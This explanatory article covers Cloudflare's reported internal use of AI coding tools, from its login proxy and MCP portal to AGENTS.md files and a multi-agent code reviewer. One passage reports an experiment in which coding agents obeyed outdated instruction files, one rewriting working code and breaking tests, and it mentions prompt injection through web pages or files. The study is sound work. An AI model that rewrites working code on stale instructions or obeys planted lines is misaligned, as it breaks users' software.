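# Cloudflare's April 2026 report that 93% of its research and development staff use AI coding tools

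## What Cloudflare announced and the terms it used

Cloudflare is an American internet infrastructure company based in San Francisco. Matthew Prince, Lee Holloway and Michelle Zatlyn founded it in 2009, and its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. Its main business is a network of computers between websites and their visitors. When someone opens a customer's site, the browser first contacts a nearby Cloudflare machine, which filters out attacks and sends back a stored copy of the page if it has one. Otherwise, it fetches the page from the customer's servers. In December 2025, Cloudflare (2025) said the network covered more than 330 cities in over 120 countries. The company had more than 332,000 paying customers at the end of that year, including 38% of the Fortune 500, according to Cloudflare's *Corporate Overview*. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $782.5 million, 39% more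 than a year earlier, as MarketWatch reported in *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026).

So many sites rely on Cloudflare's network that a single faulty change there can take down thousands of unrelated businesses. The way Cloudflare's engineers write and check code therefore matters to many people who have never heard of the company. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced that day's failure to a change in the permissions of one database system. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan to prevent more failures, reports that it lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and that a second failure on 5 December hit 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

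Cloudflare also rents out computing power through Workers, a service that lets outside developers run programs on its network. Thomas Seifert, the chief financial officer, said in Cloudflare's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the platform had more than 5.5 million developers at the end of March 2026. Two of Cloudflare's newer products are for customers who build with AI. AI Gateway passes requests to AI model providers and records use and cost. Workers AI runs models on Cloudflare's own machines.

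On 20 April 2026, three Cloudflare employees, Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia, described how the company uses these products itself in a post on its blog, *The AI engineering stack we built internally*. They reported that 3,683 people were actively using AI coding tools, programs that use a language model to help write, change or explain code. That was 60% of about 6,100 employees, and 93% of the research and development organization. They also reported 47.95 million AI requests and 295 teams using the tools. They set no minimum amount of use for an active user, and they gave the period as the last 30 days in one place and as 5 February to 15 April in another.

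### How engineers change software in a large company

A company keeps its code in repositories, which are collections of files together with the history of every change to them. Cloudflare's automatic reviewer worked in 5,169 of the company's repositories in a single month, according to *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), a companion post Cloudflare published the same day.

Engineers normally change a private copy of the code, then open a merge request (some platforms call it a pull request), which is a proposal to add the change to the shared version. A colleague reviews the diff, the list of lines added and removed, and either approves it or asks for changes. Meanwhile, a server runs automated tests, small programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should. Once the change passes review and the tests, the engineer merges it. The last step is deployment, installing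 the new version on the machines that serve customers. Careful companies deploy to a few machines first and watch for problems.

Much of the code review process is waiting. At Cloudflare, the median wait for a first review was often hours. According to Cloudflare, the reviewer would then leave a few complaints about variable names, the author would reply, and the cycle would start again.

Engineers can use an AI tool at each of these steps. Before writing anything, an engineer can ask it how an unfamiliar repository works or which team owns a service. It can draft the change, write and run the tests, and interpret the errors. It can comment on the merge request before a colleague reviews it. Around deployment, it can search error reports and performance records, because Cloudflare has connected its tools to those systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link a model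 to outside tools and data. Thakur and colleagues count 13 such connections in regular use, which offer more than 182 tools and cover systems including the company's code platform, issue tracker and internal release manager.

### Models, agents, requests and tokens

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own it can only take in and produce text, so it cannot open a file or run a test. Whether a product is a coding assistant or a coding agent depends mostly on the software around the model.

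A coding assistant in the narrow sense answers a question or suggests the next few lines, and a person does the rest. In a coding agent, software carries out the model's instructions (open this file, replace these lines, run these tests), sends the result back to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck. Most of the Cloudflare traffic that Thakur and colleagues attribute to a named tool comes from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. A much smaller part comes from Windsurf, a commercial code editor with AI built in. The 93% covers users of any such tool, so it does not distinguish engineers who hand whole tasks to an agent from those who only ask an occasional question.

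A request is one call to a language model. An agent makes a new request on each turn of its loop, so a single typed question can lead to many requests. Cloudflare's 3,683 users made 47.95 million requests in the ten weeks from 5 February to 15 April, which is about 13,000 each, or about 186 a day, weekends included. Hardly anyone types that many questions, so software must have generated most of the requests.

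Models handle text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word, and providers usually charge by the token. The context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. The standing instructions, the files, the conversation so far, and a description of every tool the model may use must all fit into it. Cloudflare's connection to GitLab, the platform that holds its repositories, originally offered 34 tools, and describing them took roughly 15,000 tokens in each request. Thakur and colleagues point out that this uses 7.5% of a 200,000-token window before the engineer has asked anything.

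The model also keeps no memory from one request to the next, so the agent's software typically resends the earlier conversation each time. A long task can therefore use far more tokens than the finished code contains. Providers reduce the cost through prompt caching, in which they reuse their earlier processing of repeated text and charge less for that text.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time. In April 2026 Cloudflare's staff used frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which those companies keep private and sell as a service. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anybody with suitable hardware can run it. (Thakur and colleagues also call these models "open-source".) Cloudflare runs open-weight models on Workers AI, including Kimi K2.5, which it added in March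 2026. The two kinds differ in price, and requests to frontier models leave Cloudflare's network while requests to Kimi stay inside it. In Thakur and colleagues' breakdown of a month of requests, about 91% went to the three frontier companies and 9% to Workers AI.

### One small bug fix

In a hypothetical example, a customer with no invoices opens a billing page and sees an error message instead of a total of zero. An engineer starts OpenCode in the right repository and describes the problem in a sentence.

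OpenCode's first request to the model contains the engineer's sentence, the descriptions of the tools, and the repository's AGENTS.md, a short file that describes how the repository works for coding agents. In the sample that Cloudflare published, the file lists the command that runs the tests, the location of the tests, and a folder of automatically generated files that agents must not edit. The file exists because, early on, agents without this local knowledge kept producing changes that Thakur and colleagues say "looked plausible and were still wrong for the repo".

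The model first outputs an instruction to search the code for the invoice total. OpenCode runs the search and sends the results in a second request, and the model responds with an instruction to open a particular file. It outputs an edit that handles the empty list after the third request, and the command to run the tests after the fourth. One test fails, so the model outputs a correction after the fifth request and a command to rerun the tests after the sixth. All the tests pass, and the model responds to the seventh request with a short summary for the engineer. The whole process may take a few minutes.

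The engineer reads the diff, perhaps eight lines long, and can still discard it. If it looks right, they open a merge request, which automatically starts a second AI system, Cloudflare's AI code reviewer. The reviewer sorts changes by size and risk. It assigns two agents to eight lines in an ordinary file and seven or more to a large or security-sensitive change. The median review, across changes of all sizes, takes 3 minutes and 39 seconds. If the reviewer finds the same fault in a neighbouring function, the engineer has OpenCode fix that too and submits the new version, and the reviewer runs again. Cloudflare reports an average of 2.7 runs per merge request.

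A human colleague still takes part in the review. Cloudflare writes that the AI reviewer "isn't a replacement for human code review, at least not yet", partly because it has access to the changed code and the code around it but not to the reasons for the system's design. Once the fix has its approvals and passes the tests, the engineer merges it and it goes out to customers.

This afternoon's work would appear in usage statistics as one active user, one merge request and well over a dozen requests. The user would count as one active user whether they did this every day or only once.

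### Who published the figures, and why

Ayush Thakur, Scott Roe-Meschke and Rajesh Bhatia wrote the April report, and all three work on the tools it describes. Thakur built the system that generates the AGENTS.md files and the link between OpenCode and AI Gateway, Roe-Meschke manages the Developer Productivity team, and Bhatia leads the company's Productivity Platform function. They say they published the report "to close out Agents Week" because the internal tools run on the products that Cloudflare was launching and improving that week.

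Agents Week was a run of product launches. Cloudflare made more than 20 announcements between 12 and 17 April, according to webhosting.today's *Cloudflare agents week every announcement day by day* (2026), and published a few more posts on 20 April. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare expands Agent Cloud with new tools* (2026) quotes a statement from 13 April in which Prince, now chief executive, promised to make Cloudflare "the definitive platform for the agentic web". Cloudflare held another Agents Week in August, which Jones, Samborski and Liao summarised in *Everything we launched during Agents Week*.

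Cloudflare was also under pressure from competitors. On 8 April Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers at $0.08 per session-hour, and on 10 April Cloudflare's shares fell 11% during the day's trading. webhosting.today calls Agents Week Cloudflare's "structured response". That can be only partly right, because Cloudflare could not have built more than 20 products in four days. The rivalry may explain the tone of the week, but most of the work must have been under way already.

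The April report overlaps closely with the sales campaign. *Building the agentic cloud* (Lu and Wang, 2026) lists the week's launches, and several also appear in the April report as parts of the internal system: the isolated environments in which agents build and test code, the engine for long multi-step jobs, and the company's recommended design for MCP connections. Thakur and colleagues stress that everything in their table of components is a product on sale except Backstage, an open-source tool that Spotify originally built and Cloudflare uses to catalogue its software. Their post ends with a command that readers can run to start building on Cloudflare.

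In the April report, Cloudflare describes its own use of products it sells. The figures are still worth considering, because only Cloudflare has the logs and the report includes some details an advertiser would not have picked, such as the large share of requests that went to other companies' models. But Cloudflare chose which numbers to publish and how to define them, and high numbers help it sell its products.

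### Outline of events

- **May 2025:** Cloudflare starts the project with a temporary team of engineers from across the company. The date follows from Thakur and colleagues, who wrote in April 2026 that the work had begun eleven months earlier.
- **November 2025:** AI use inside the company reaches what Prince, speaking to investors in Cloudflare's earnings call six months later, named as the "tipping point".
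- **March 2026:** Cloudflare's published data on the AI code reviewer begin on 10 March. Kimi K2.5 becomes available on Workers AI in the same month.
- **20 April 2026:** The April report appears, with the 93% figure, alongside the companion post on code review.
- **7 May 2026:** Prince and Zatlyn, in *Building for the future*, announce that Cloudflare will cut more than 1,100 jobs, and cite the growth of AI use at the company. On the earnings call that day Prince puts the share of research and development staff who use the tools at 97%.
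- **19 October 2026:** The cost of each AI code review had doubled, and engineers responded by cutting the bill for running the models by 68%, according to Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026).

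## How the tools were built, from May 2025

Cloudflare named the temporary team of May 2025 iMARS, short for Internal MCP Agent/Server Rollout Squad. Its first aim was to build MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that connects AI agents to one company system, such as the issue tracker, through a set of operations called tools. One tool might fetch a ticket, and another might change its description. Without these servers, an agent could edit files on an engineer's laptop, but it had no access to the ticket in which a customer reported the bug or to the live service's error logs.

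iMARS soon concluded that the connections alone were not enough. The project grew to cover how Cloudflare writes down its engineering standards, how it reviews code, and how it spreads a change across thousands of repositories. The Developer Productivity team, which also runs the company's build and test systems, took over the long-term work.

### What "internally built" means

Thakur and colleagues describe an engineering stack "we built internally", but Cloudflare's engineers work in OpenCode, Windsurf and other coding clients made elsewhere. In the breakdown by provider, 91% of requests go to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cloudflare runs the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on its own machines but did not develop it.

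Cloudflare built the layer between the client and the model, which handles login, routes requests, connects agents to company systems, and gives them information about each repository and the company's rules. Thakur and colleagues concede that "none of these pieces are especially novel on their own" and say the value lies in how Cloudflare combined them. The lack of novelty makes the eleven-month timetable easier to believe. It also means another company could assemble much the same system, since many suppliers sell standard login services, proxies and usage logs.

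### From the login command to the model

A new user types one command, `opencode auth login`, followed by an internal web address. OpenCode then fetches a settings file from a fixed location at that address. One part of the file contains the login instructions, and the other lists the model providers, MCP connections, ready-made agents and commands, and default permissions.

OpenCode then starts the login, and the user signs in through single sign-on, with the same account they use for every other system at Cloudflare. Cloudflare Access, the company's product for controlling who can reach internal systems, returns a signed login token, a short piece of text that identifies the user. The signature lets another program check that Access issued the login token and that nobody has altered it. OpenCode saves the login token and applies the shared settings, and the user can start work without editing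 a file or pasting in a key.

Suppose the engineer with the billing bug now types a question. The request travels like this:

1. OpenCode attaches the login token and sends the request to Cloudflare's proxy, a small program on Workers that all of OpenCode's model traffic passes through. The path in the web address shows which provider the request is for.
2. The proxy checks the login token. It then looks up the engineer's email address in a database and finds the random identifier that belongs to it.
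3. The proxy removes the login token from the request. In its place it inserts the secret API key, which the laptop never holds, and the random identifier.
4. AI Gateway records the usage and cost under that identifier and passes the request to the provider, for example Anthropic.
5. The answer comes back through AI Gateway and the proxy, which passes it straight on to OpenCode.

Connecting OpenCode directly to AI Gateway would have been simpler to set up, but Thakur and colleagues count adding a proxy between them among the decisions they got right early. Because every request passes through it, Cloudflare could later add cost tracking for each user, a central list of models and permission checks without changing anything on people's laptops. A single deployment now updates the setup of more than 3,000 people. Keeping the keys on the server also means users can't paste them into a repository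 by accident, which someone would eventually do if each of the 3,683 users had a copy.

Usage is only partly anonymous. AI Gateway and the model providers receive the random identifier instead of an email address, but Cloudflare keeps the table that links the two, so people inside the company with access to it could still connect usage to a person. The proxy hides the user's identity from the provider but still passes on the question and any source code that OpenCode sends with it. For OpenAI's models, Cloudflare adds an instruction not to store the request, and an hourly job applies it to new models as they appear.

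Central control also has limits. Engineers' own settings override the shared defaults, so engineers can loosen the permissions of the agents on their own machines. The chain described above is for OpenCode. Thakur and colleagues write that the proxy could serve other coding assistants "if we plug in additional coding assistant tools later", which implies that Windsurf and the other tools did not yet go through it.

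### One portal for more than 182 tools

The simplest way to use MCP is to download a server and run it on a laptop. Cloudflare's Agents Week post *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026) says the company decided against this very early on because downloaded servers may come from unvetted sources or be old versions with known flaws, and because security staff can neither see which servers people run nor update them.

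A central team runs the MCP servers on Cloudflare's own network, from one shared code base. An employee who wants to connect another system first needs approval from the company's AI governance team. They then copy a template and write the definitions of the new tools. By default, the template blocks any operation that changes data and keeps a log for audits.

Employees reach all 13 servers, with their 182 or more tools, through a single address called the MCP server portal. They log in once and see only the tools they have permission to use. In Cloudflare's example, the finance group can only read the code repository through one portal, while engineers on company laptops can read and change it through another. Administrators can also stop certain data, such as personal details, from reaching a particular server.

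Connecting so many systems used up space in the model's limited context window, because an MCP client normally sends the description of every tool with every request. The descriptions of Cloudflare's 34 GitLab tools took 15,000 tokens, or about 441 per tool. At that size, 182 tools would take about 80,000 tokens, or 40% of a 200,000-token window.

The true figure was probably lower, because the GitLab descriptions seem to have been unusually long. In another measurement, Cloudflare found that 52 tools from four of its internal servers took about 9,400 tokens, or 181 per tool. At that size, 182 tools would take about 33,000 tokens, or 16% of the window, which is still a lot for descriptions of tools that most tasks don't use.

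Cloudflare's solution is Code Mode, which replaces all the descriptions with two tools, one for searching and one for executing. The model searches by writing a few lines of JavaScript that filter the portal's full list of tools and return only the relevant names and inputs. It then uses the tool for executing by writing a short program that calls the tools it found. The portal runs this program in an isolated environment, and passwords and keys stay out of the model's context, according to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

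In Cloudflare's worked example, an agent has to add text from a Google Drive document to a ticket in Jira, an issue tracker. Its first program searches the list for tools with "jira" or "drive" in their names. Its second program finds the tickets in progress, fetches the document, adds the text to the first ticket and returns the ticket's number. With ordinary MCP, the model would have received descriptions of every Jira and Google tool and then made three calls. With Code Mode it makes two, and the document's text never has to pass through the model.

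Code Mode cut the descriptions of the 52 tools by 94%, from 9,400 tokens to about 600, and that total stays the same however many servers Cloudflare adds. The programs the model writes and the search results also use tokens, so the reduction for a whole task must be smaller. Letting a program do several steps at once also carries some risk. The sample program changes whichever ticket comes first in the results. An agent working one step at a time would have the list of tickets in its context before changing anything, and could pick the right one.

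Cloudflare announced Code Mode for portals on 26 March 2026 and turned it on by default. Unless Cloudflare's staff had it earlier, they used the portal without it for seven of the ten weeks that the 47.95 million requests cover.

### Changes that looked right and were wrong

Thakur and colleagues usually traced the plausible but wrong changes in the early rollout to missing local knowledge, such as the right test command, the team's current conventions, or which parts of the code were off-limits. For example, an agent might fix a bug in a file that another program generates. The fix works until the next build, when that program rewrites the file and the bug comes back.

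Part of the missing knowledge lies outside any single repository. Cloudflare keeps it in Backstage, its software catalogue, which has more than 16,000 entries, including 2,055 services, 228 APIs, 1,302 databases and 375 teams. Backstage also records who owns each service and which other services and databases it relies on. It has its own MCP server, with 13 tools, so an agent about to change a service can look up what else might break. Thakur and colleagues say iMARS needed this structured information before it could build useful MCP servers.

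Knowledge about a particular repository goes into its AGENTS.md file. The file for the invoice service in the earlier example might look like this:

```
AGENTS.md: invoice service

Commands
  Run the tests:    npm test
  Check the style:  npm run lint

Where things are
  Each page has its own file in src/pages.
  The tests for src/pages/total.ts are in tests/total.test.ts.

Rules
  Store money as whole cents, never as decimals.
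  Handle errors as the Engineering Codex requires.
  Do not edit anything in generated/.

Connections
  Relies on: login service, currency service
  Used by: customer dashboard
```

Writing thousands of these by hand would have taken a long time, so Cloudflare automated the first draft. A program gets the repository's owner and connections from Backstage. It then examines the repository to identify the programming language, build system, test software and folder layout, and finds the company standards that apply to them. A language model turns this into a short document, and the program opens a merge request so the team that owns the repository can correct the draft.

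Cloudflare has processed about 3,900 repositories in this way. Its AI code reviewer worked in 5,169 repositories in a single month, so at least about 1,200 of them had no file from this process. Thakur and colleagues do not report how many teams accepted the draft, or how much they changed. They admit that the first drafts were sometimes poor, especially for repositories with several languages or unusual build systems. They judge even these drafts "much better" than leaving agents to work everything out from the code, but give no measurements.

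Cloudflare keeps its company-wide engineering standards in the Engineering Codex. It used AI to condense them into short rules of the form "if you need X, use Y", and packages the rules as a skill, a set of linked instruction files for agents. An agent starts with an overview and follows links to the relevant pages as needed, which saves space in the context window, much as Code Mode does. An engineer can ask, for example, how to handle errors in a service written in Rust, or have an agent check code against the rules.

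The Network Firewall team used the Codex for a full audit of a program called rampartd. Several agents checked the program against each requirement and agreed on whether it complied fully, partly or not at all. The agents also listed the violations and how to fix them. Thakur and colleagues say such an audit used to take weeks of manual work, but they don't say how long this one took or whether anyone checked the agents' verdicts.

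Thakur and colleagues write that with the catalogue, the AGENTS.md files and the Codex connected, "the first draft is usually close enough to ship", which was not the case six months earlier. The models also improved over those six months, and by April 2026 Cloudflare was using Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 for its hardest reviews. Better models could have produced better first drafts without any new files, and Cloudflare has published nothing that separates the two effects.

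### What experiments show about AGENTS.md files

During 2026, several groups of researchers ran the missing comparison, giving the same agent the same task with and without a context file (the general name for AGENTS.md and similar files). Most of the tasks came from real changes to open-source projects. The agent started from the code as it was before the change, and the researchers then checked its work with tests it could not access.

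*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. It used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from less popular projects whose developers had written a context file. Context files generated by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, which could easily be chance, and raised the cost of running the models by 20% and 23%. The developers' own files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by up to 19%. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

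Cloudflare's files fall between the two kinds. A model writes them, but it uses information from the catalogue that is not in the repository, and the owning team can edit the result. How close they come to the better kind probably depends on how carefully the teams edit, which Cloudflare doesn't describe.

Newer models gave much the same result. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three Python repositories, for a total of 288 runs. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with the full file, while Codex passed 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. The experiment was small, and Khatri calculates that reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take at least 120 tasks.

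Khatri also examined the attempts that narrowly failed, which bear directly on Cloudflare's diagnosis. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but instead it waited for a failure and tried again. In another, the agent found the right rule in the code but applied it incorrectly. All the near misses came from poor programming rather than from missing facts about the repository that a file could have supplied.

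This seems to contradict Cloudflare's explanation that agents fail because they lack local knowledge. If they fail for lack of skill, 3,900 files of local facts should change little. But the experiments use public code, much of it in Python, and Gloaguen and colleagues point out that models may have learned about such projects and their tools in training. Models from outside companies are unlikely to have learned the conventions of Cloudflare's private repositories.

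The experiments' success rates would also mostly miss the sort of failure Cloudflare described. A change counts as a success if it passes the tests, but it can pass every test and still be in the wrong folder, ignore the team's conventions, or edit a file that the next build will overwrite. So the experiments give good reason to doubt that an AGENTS.md file makes an agent better at solving hard problems, but they leave open whether it makes the agent's changes fit the repository better.

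There is clear evidence that agents follow the instructions in these files. In Gloaguen and colleagues' runs, agents used uv, a program for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. One of Khatri's repositories had a file warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that file in its context, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. That result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such gain.

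There is less evidence that descriptions of where files are help agents. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before reaching a file it needed to change, and context files did not meaningfully reduce the number. In the invoice example, this would favour the test command and the rule about generated files over the description of the folders. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only the instructions an agent needs and cannot find in the project's existing documentation.

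Researchers disagree about cost. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten repositories. With an AGENTS.md file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. But the median total, which includes the much larger amount of text the model reads, rose slightly. Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code was correct, and checked only 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt. All the changes were under about 100 lines. The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment had longer tasks, and with a file they searched more, ran more tests and cost more. A file might therefore save Cloudflare time on small fixes but raise its costs on large ones.

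Two experiments found higher success rates with files. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 50% of 58 selected tasks without rules and between 57% and 64% with them. Rules picked at random did as well as rules chosen by hand. The researchers suggest that any set of instructions may prompt the model to work more carefully. A simpler explanation is chance, because the agent solved 60% of the same tasks without rules in a second experiment. That 10-point difference is about as large as the supposed gain from rules. Zhang and colleagues also tested only general advice, leaving out the project-specific instructions that are the main content of Cloudflare's files.

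Zhang and colleagues removed rules one at a time and found that the three that had helped were all prohibitions, such as not to refactor unrelated code, while the four that had done harm were all positive instructions, such as to follow the code style. With only seven rules, this is at most a hint, but it fits the argument for lines like "do not edit anything in generated/", which rule out a specific mistake.

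*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) provides the better evidence for a gain. Its agent, which used a small open-weight model, solved 25.5% of tasks without guidance and 28.3% with a guidance file that software had generated from the repository's structure. To improve the file, a model invented ten small bugs, tried to fix them using the file, and revised it where the attempts went wrong. After three to five rounds, the agent solved 33.0% of the real tasks. Individual patches were no more likely to be correct than before, but the agent produced usable patches far more often because the better file helped it find the right place in the code.

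Cloudflare's generator, as Thakur and colleagues describe it, analyses the repository and writes a draft, which a team then reviews. The process stops there, at about the stage of Shepard and Albrecht's first file. Testing each draft on a few invented bugs might help more than another round of editing, but it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to frontier models, which navigate a repository much better without help.

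*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code quality beyond whether the code passes tests. It compares open-source repositories before and after their developers adopted coding agents as their first AI tool. Cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in repositories without committed instructions for AI tools and by 27% in those with them. Cloudflare hoped for this sort of benefit, which the experiments with tests can't detect. But the study didn't assign the instructions at random, and teams that write them probably take more care over their code in general. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say this may explain part of the gap.

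### When the files go out of date

An AI instruction file that was accurate in April may be wrong by June. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also examined private repositories from 27 companies and found that developers had never updated 73.8% of these files after adding them. Thakur and colleagues warned that an outdated AGENTS.md "can be worse than no file at all".

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, measured how much harm an outdated instruction file can do. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention while all the existing code used another. They had Claude Code, with Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, with GPT-6 Sol, add a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote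 working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The agent's software presents the instruction file as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over such output, so that a malicious line hidden in a web page or a file cannot take control of an agent. An old line in AGENTS.md gets the same priority. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own settings, giving existing code precedence over documentation that contradicts it, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and every run passed its tests.

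Every project in this experiment had a file, so the experiment does not directly test whether an outdated file is worse than none. The broken tests in the Codex runs make that plausible, since an agent without a file would have had no reason to rewrite the code. Cloudflare could add a similar sentence to the shared settings that OpenCode downloads at login, which would reach everyone at once. The precaution Thakur and colleagues describe is the AI code reviewer, which can flag a merge request when the change suggests that AGENTS.md needs an update. They don't report how often it does so, or how often the team then corrects the file.

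## Automatic review of every code change, from March 2026

Merge requests at Cloudflare often waited hours for a first review, and the company built its AI code reviewer to deal with this delay. It also counts the reviewer as part of Code Orange, the plan it drew up after two outages in late 2025 showed how much damage a single wrong assumption in the code could do.

### The outages behind Code Orange

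In both outages, a bad setting spread across the whole network within seconds. On 18 November 2025, after engineers changed a database's permissions, a query that compiled a list of signals for spotting bots began returning duplicate entries. The list normally had about 60 signals, and the software on Cloudflare's network had room for 200. When the list grew past 200, a line of Rust code crashed the program instead of handling the error, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. Prince called it Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

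On 5 December, engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. An internal testing tool didn't support the fix, so they switched the tool off through a system that applies settings everywhere at once. Code written in the Lua language then tried to read a result that no longer existed. According to Cloudflare (2025), this bug had gone undetected for many years, and the newer version of the software, written in Rust, didn't have it.

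Under Code Orange, the repair work took priority over everything else at the company. Cloudflare planned to release configuration changes gradually, as it already did with software, make system failures less severe, and give staff faster access to their tools in an emergency. The December plan did not include AI code review.

The AI reviewer had become part of the effort by 1 May 2026, when Cloudflare announced that the work was complete. The Engineering Codex was now mandatory, and the reviewer checked code against it. One rule bans `.unwrap()`, the Rust method behind the November crash, outside tests and build scripts. Cloudflare argued that if it had enforced such rules earlier, both outages "would have been rejected merge requests instead of global incidents".

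This is plausible for the `.unwrap()` line, which a reviewer with that rule would probably have caught when an engineer first submitted it. The Lua bug was years old, so the reviewer would have had to exist years earlier to catch it. The changes that set off the outages would have been much harder to catch. A change to database permissions doesn't show that a bot-detection program elsewhere will crash, and Cloudflare lists effects across systems among the reviewer's weaknesses. Gradual release is a more direct protection, because it should confine such a failure to a small share of traffic even if every reviewer misses the bug.

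### From one prompt to seven specialists

Cloudflare first tried several existing review tools. Many worked well, but none offered enough customisation for a company of its size. Its engineers then put a diff into a single rough prompt and asked a model to find bugs. The model returned vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and recommended error handling for functions that already had it.

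The system that replaced this experiment splits the job among several agents. It runs on OpenCode, in the same automatic pipeline as the tests. It first discards files that would only waste the agents' attention, such as lists of package versions and most generated code. It then assigns the merge request to one of three tiers:

- **Trivial:** up to 10 changed lines in up to 20 files. Two agents take part, a coordinator and one general reviewer.
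- **Lite:** up to 100 changed lines in up to 20 files. Four agents take part.
- **Full:** anything larger, and any change to a file whose path suggests security, such as a folder named `auth` or `crypto`. At least seven agents take part.

Cloudflare's table of review tiers gives "more than 50 files" as the threshold for a full review, but its published code also requires a full review for small changes spread over 21 to 50 files.

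The seven specialists cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, the Codex, and whether the repository's AGENTS.md is up to date. Each has instructions on what to report and ignore. For example, the security agent must report passwords left in the code and ways around a login, but must ignore theoretical risks and problems in code that the change doesn't affect. Cloudflare found the instructions on what to ignore more valuable, because without them the agents produced so many speculative warnings that engineers would have stopped reading them.

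Specialists label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. "Critical" means that the problem will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit it. The findings go to the coordinator, which runs on a top model (Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 in April 2026), while the specialists use cheaper ones. The coordinator merges duplicates and drops findings that look speculative, petty or wrong. If it is unsure, it can check the source code. It then posts a single comment and makes a decision based on what is left:

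| Remaining findings | Decision |
|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approve |
| Other suggestions, or some warnings but no risk to the live service | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that together suggest a risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to the live service | Block the merge |

Cloudflare set these rules to favour approval, so one warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't hold it up. A human reviewer can also overrule the system by commenting "break glass". The system then approves the change whatever the agents found, and records the override. This lets engineers ship an urgent fix even when a model provider is down.

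### A 60-line change

Suppose an engineer adds currency conversion to the invoice page from the earlier example, changing 60 lines in four files. None of the file paths suggests security-related code, so the change goes to the lite tier. The coordinator starts the code quality agent, the documentation agent and a third agent that Cloudflare doesn't name in its description of this tier.

The code quality agent reports that the page will crash if the currency service returns no exchange rate, and labels this critical. It also flags a variable name. The documentation agent reports the same crash, and adds that the setup guide doesn't mention a new setting. The coordinator checks the source code and confirms that nothing else handles a missing rate. It keeps one copy of that finding, drops the comment about the name, and blocks the merge. Within a few minutes of opening the merge request, the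 engineer has a comment with one critical finding and one suggestion.

The engineer fixes the crash and replies "won't fix" to the suggestion, because another team maintains the guide. Submitting the new version starts a second review, in which the coordinator also receives its earlier comment and the engineer's reply. The system automatically closes the discussion of the crash and treats the suggestion as settled. No findings remain, so the coordinator approves the change, and a human colleague can concentrate on whether the conversion belongs on this page. If the engineer had replied "I disagree" instead, the coordinator would have considered their reasons and either dropped the suggestion or defended it. If one of the four files had been in an `auth` folder, the full set of specialists would have reviewed the same 60 lines.

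### The first month's figures

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and 99% finished within 10 minutes and 21 seconds. About 60% were full reviews. The average review cost $1.19.

Thakur and colleagues write that every merge request at Cloudflare gets an AI review, and in May the company said it applied the Codex checks "without exception" to its entire codebase. More precisely, Thakur and colleagues report that the reviewer covers 100% of the repositories on the standard pipeline, but they don't say how many repositories are outside it. The reviewer processed 48,095 merge requests, or about 11,000 a week. This is well above the recent average of 8,700 in the April report, so the two counts probably cover different things. For example, one may leave out merge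 requests that engineers abandoned.

The agents produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. The number of separate problems may be much smaller, because the coordinator must report a problem again when an engineer submits a new version without fixing it. Cloudflare doesn't say whether the total includes these repeats.

Cloudflare also published the findings of each specialist. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

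| Specialist | Critical | Warning | Suggestion | Total | Critical share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code quality | 6,460 | 29,974 | 38,464 | 74,898 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 155 | 9,438 | 16,839 | 26,432 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 65 | 5,032 | 9,518 | 14,615 | 0.4% |
| Security | 484 | 5,685 | 5,816 | 11,985 | 4.0% |
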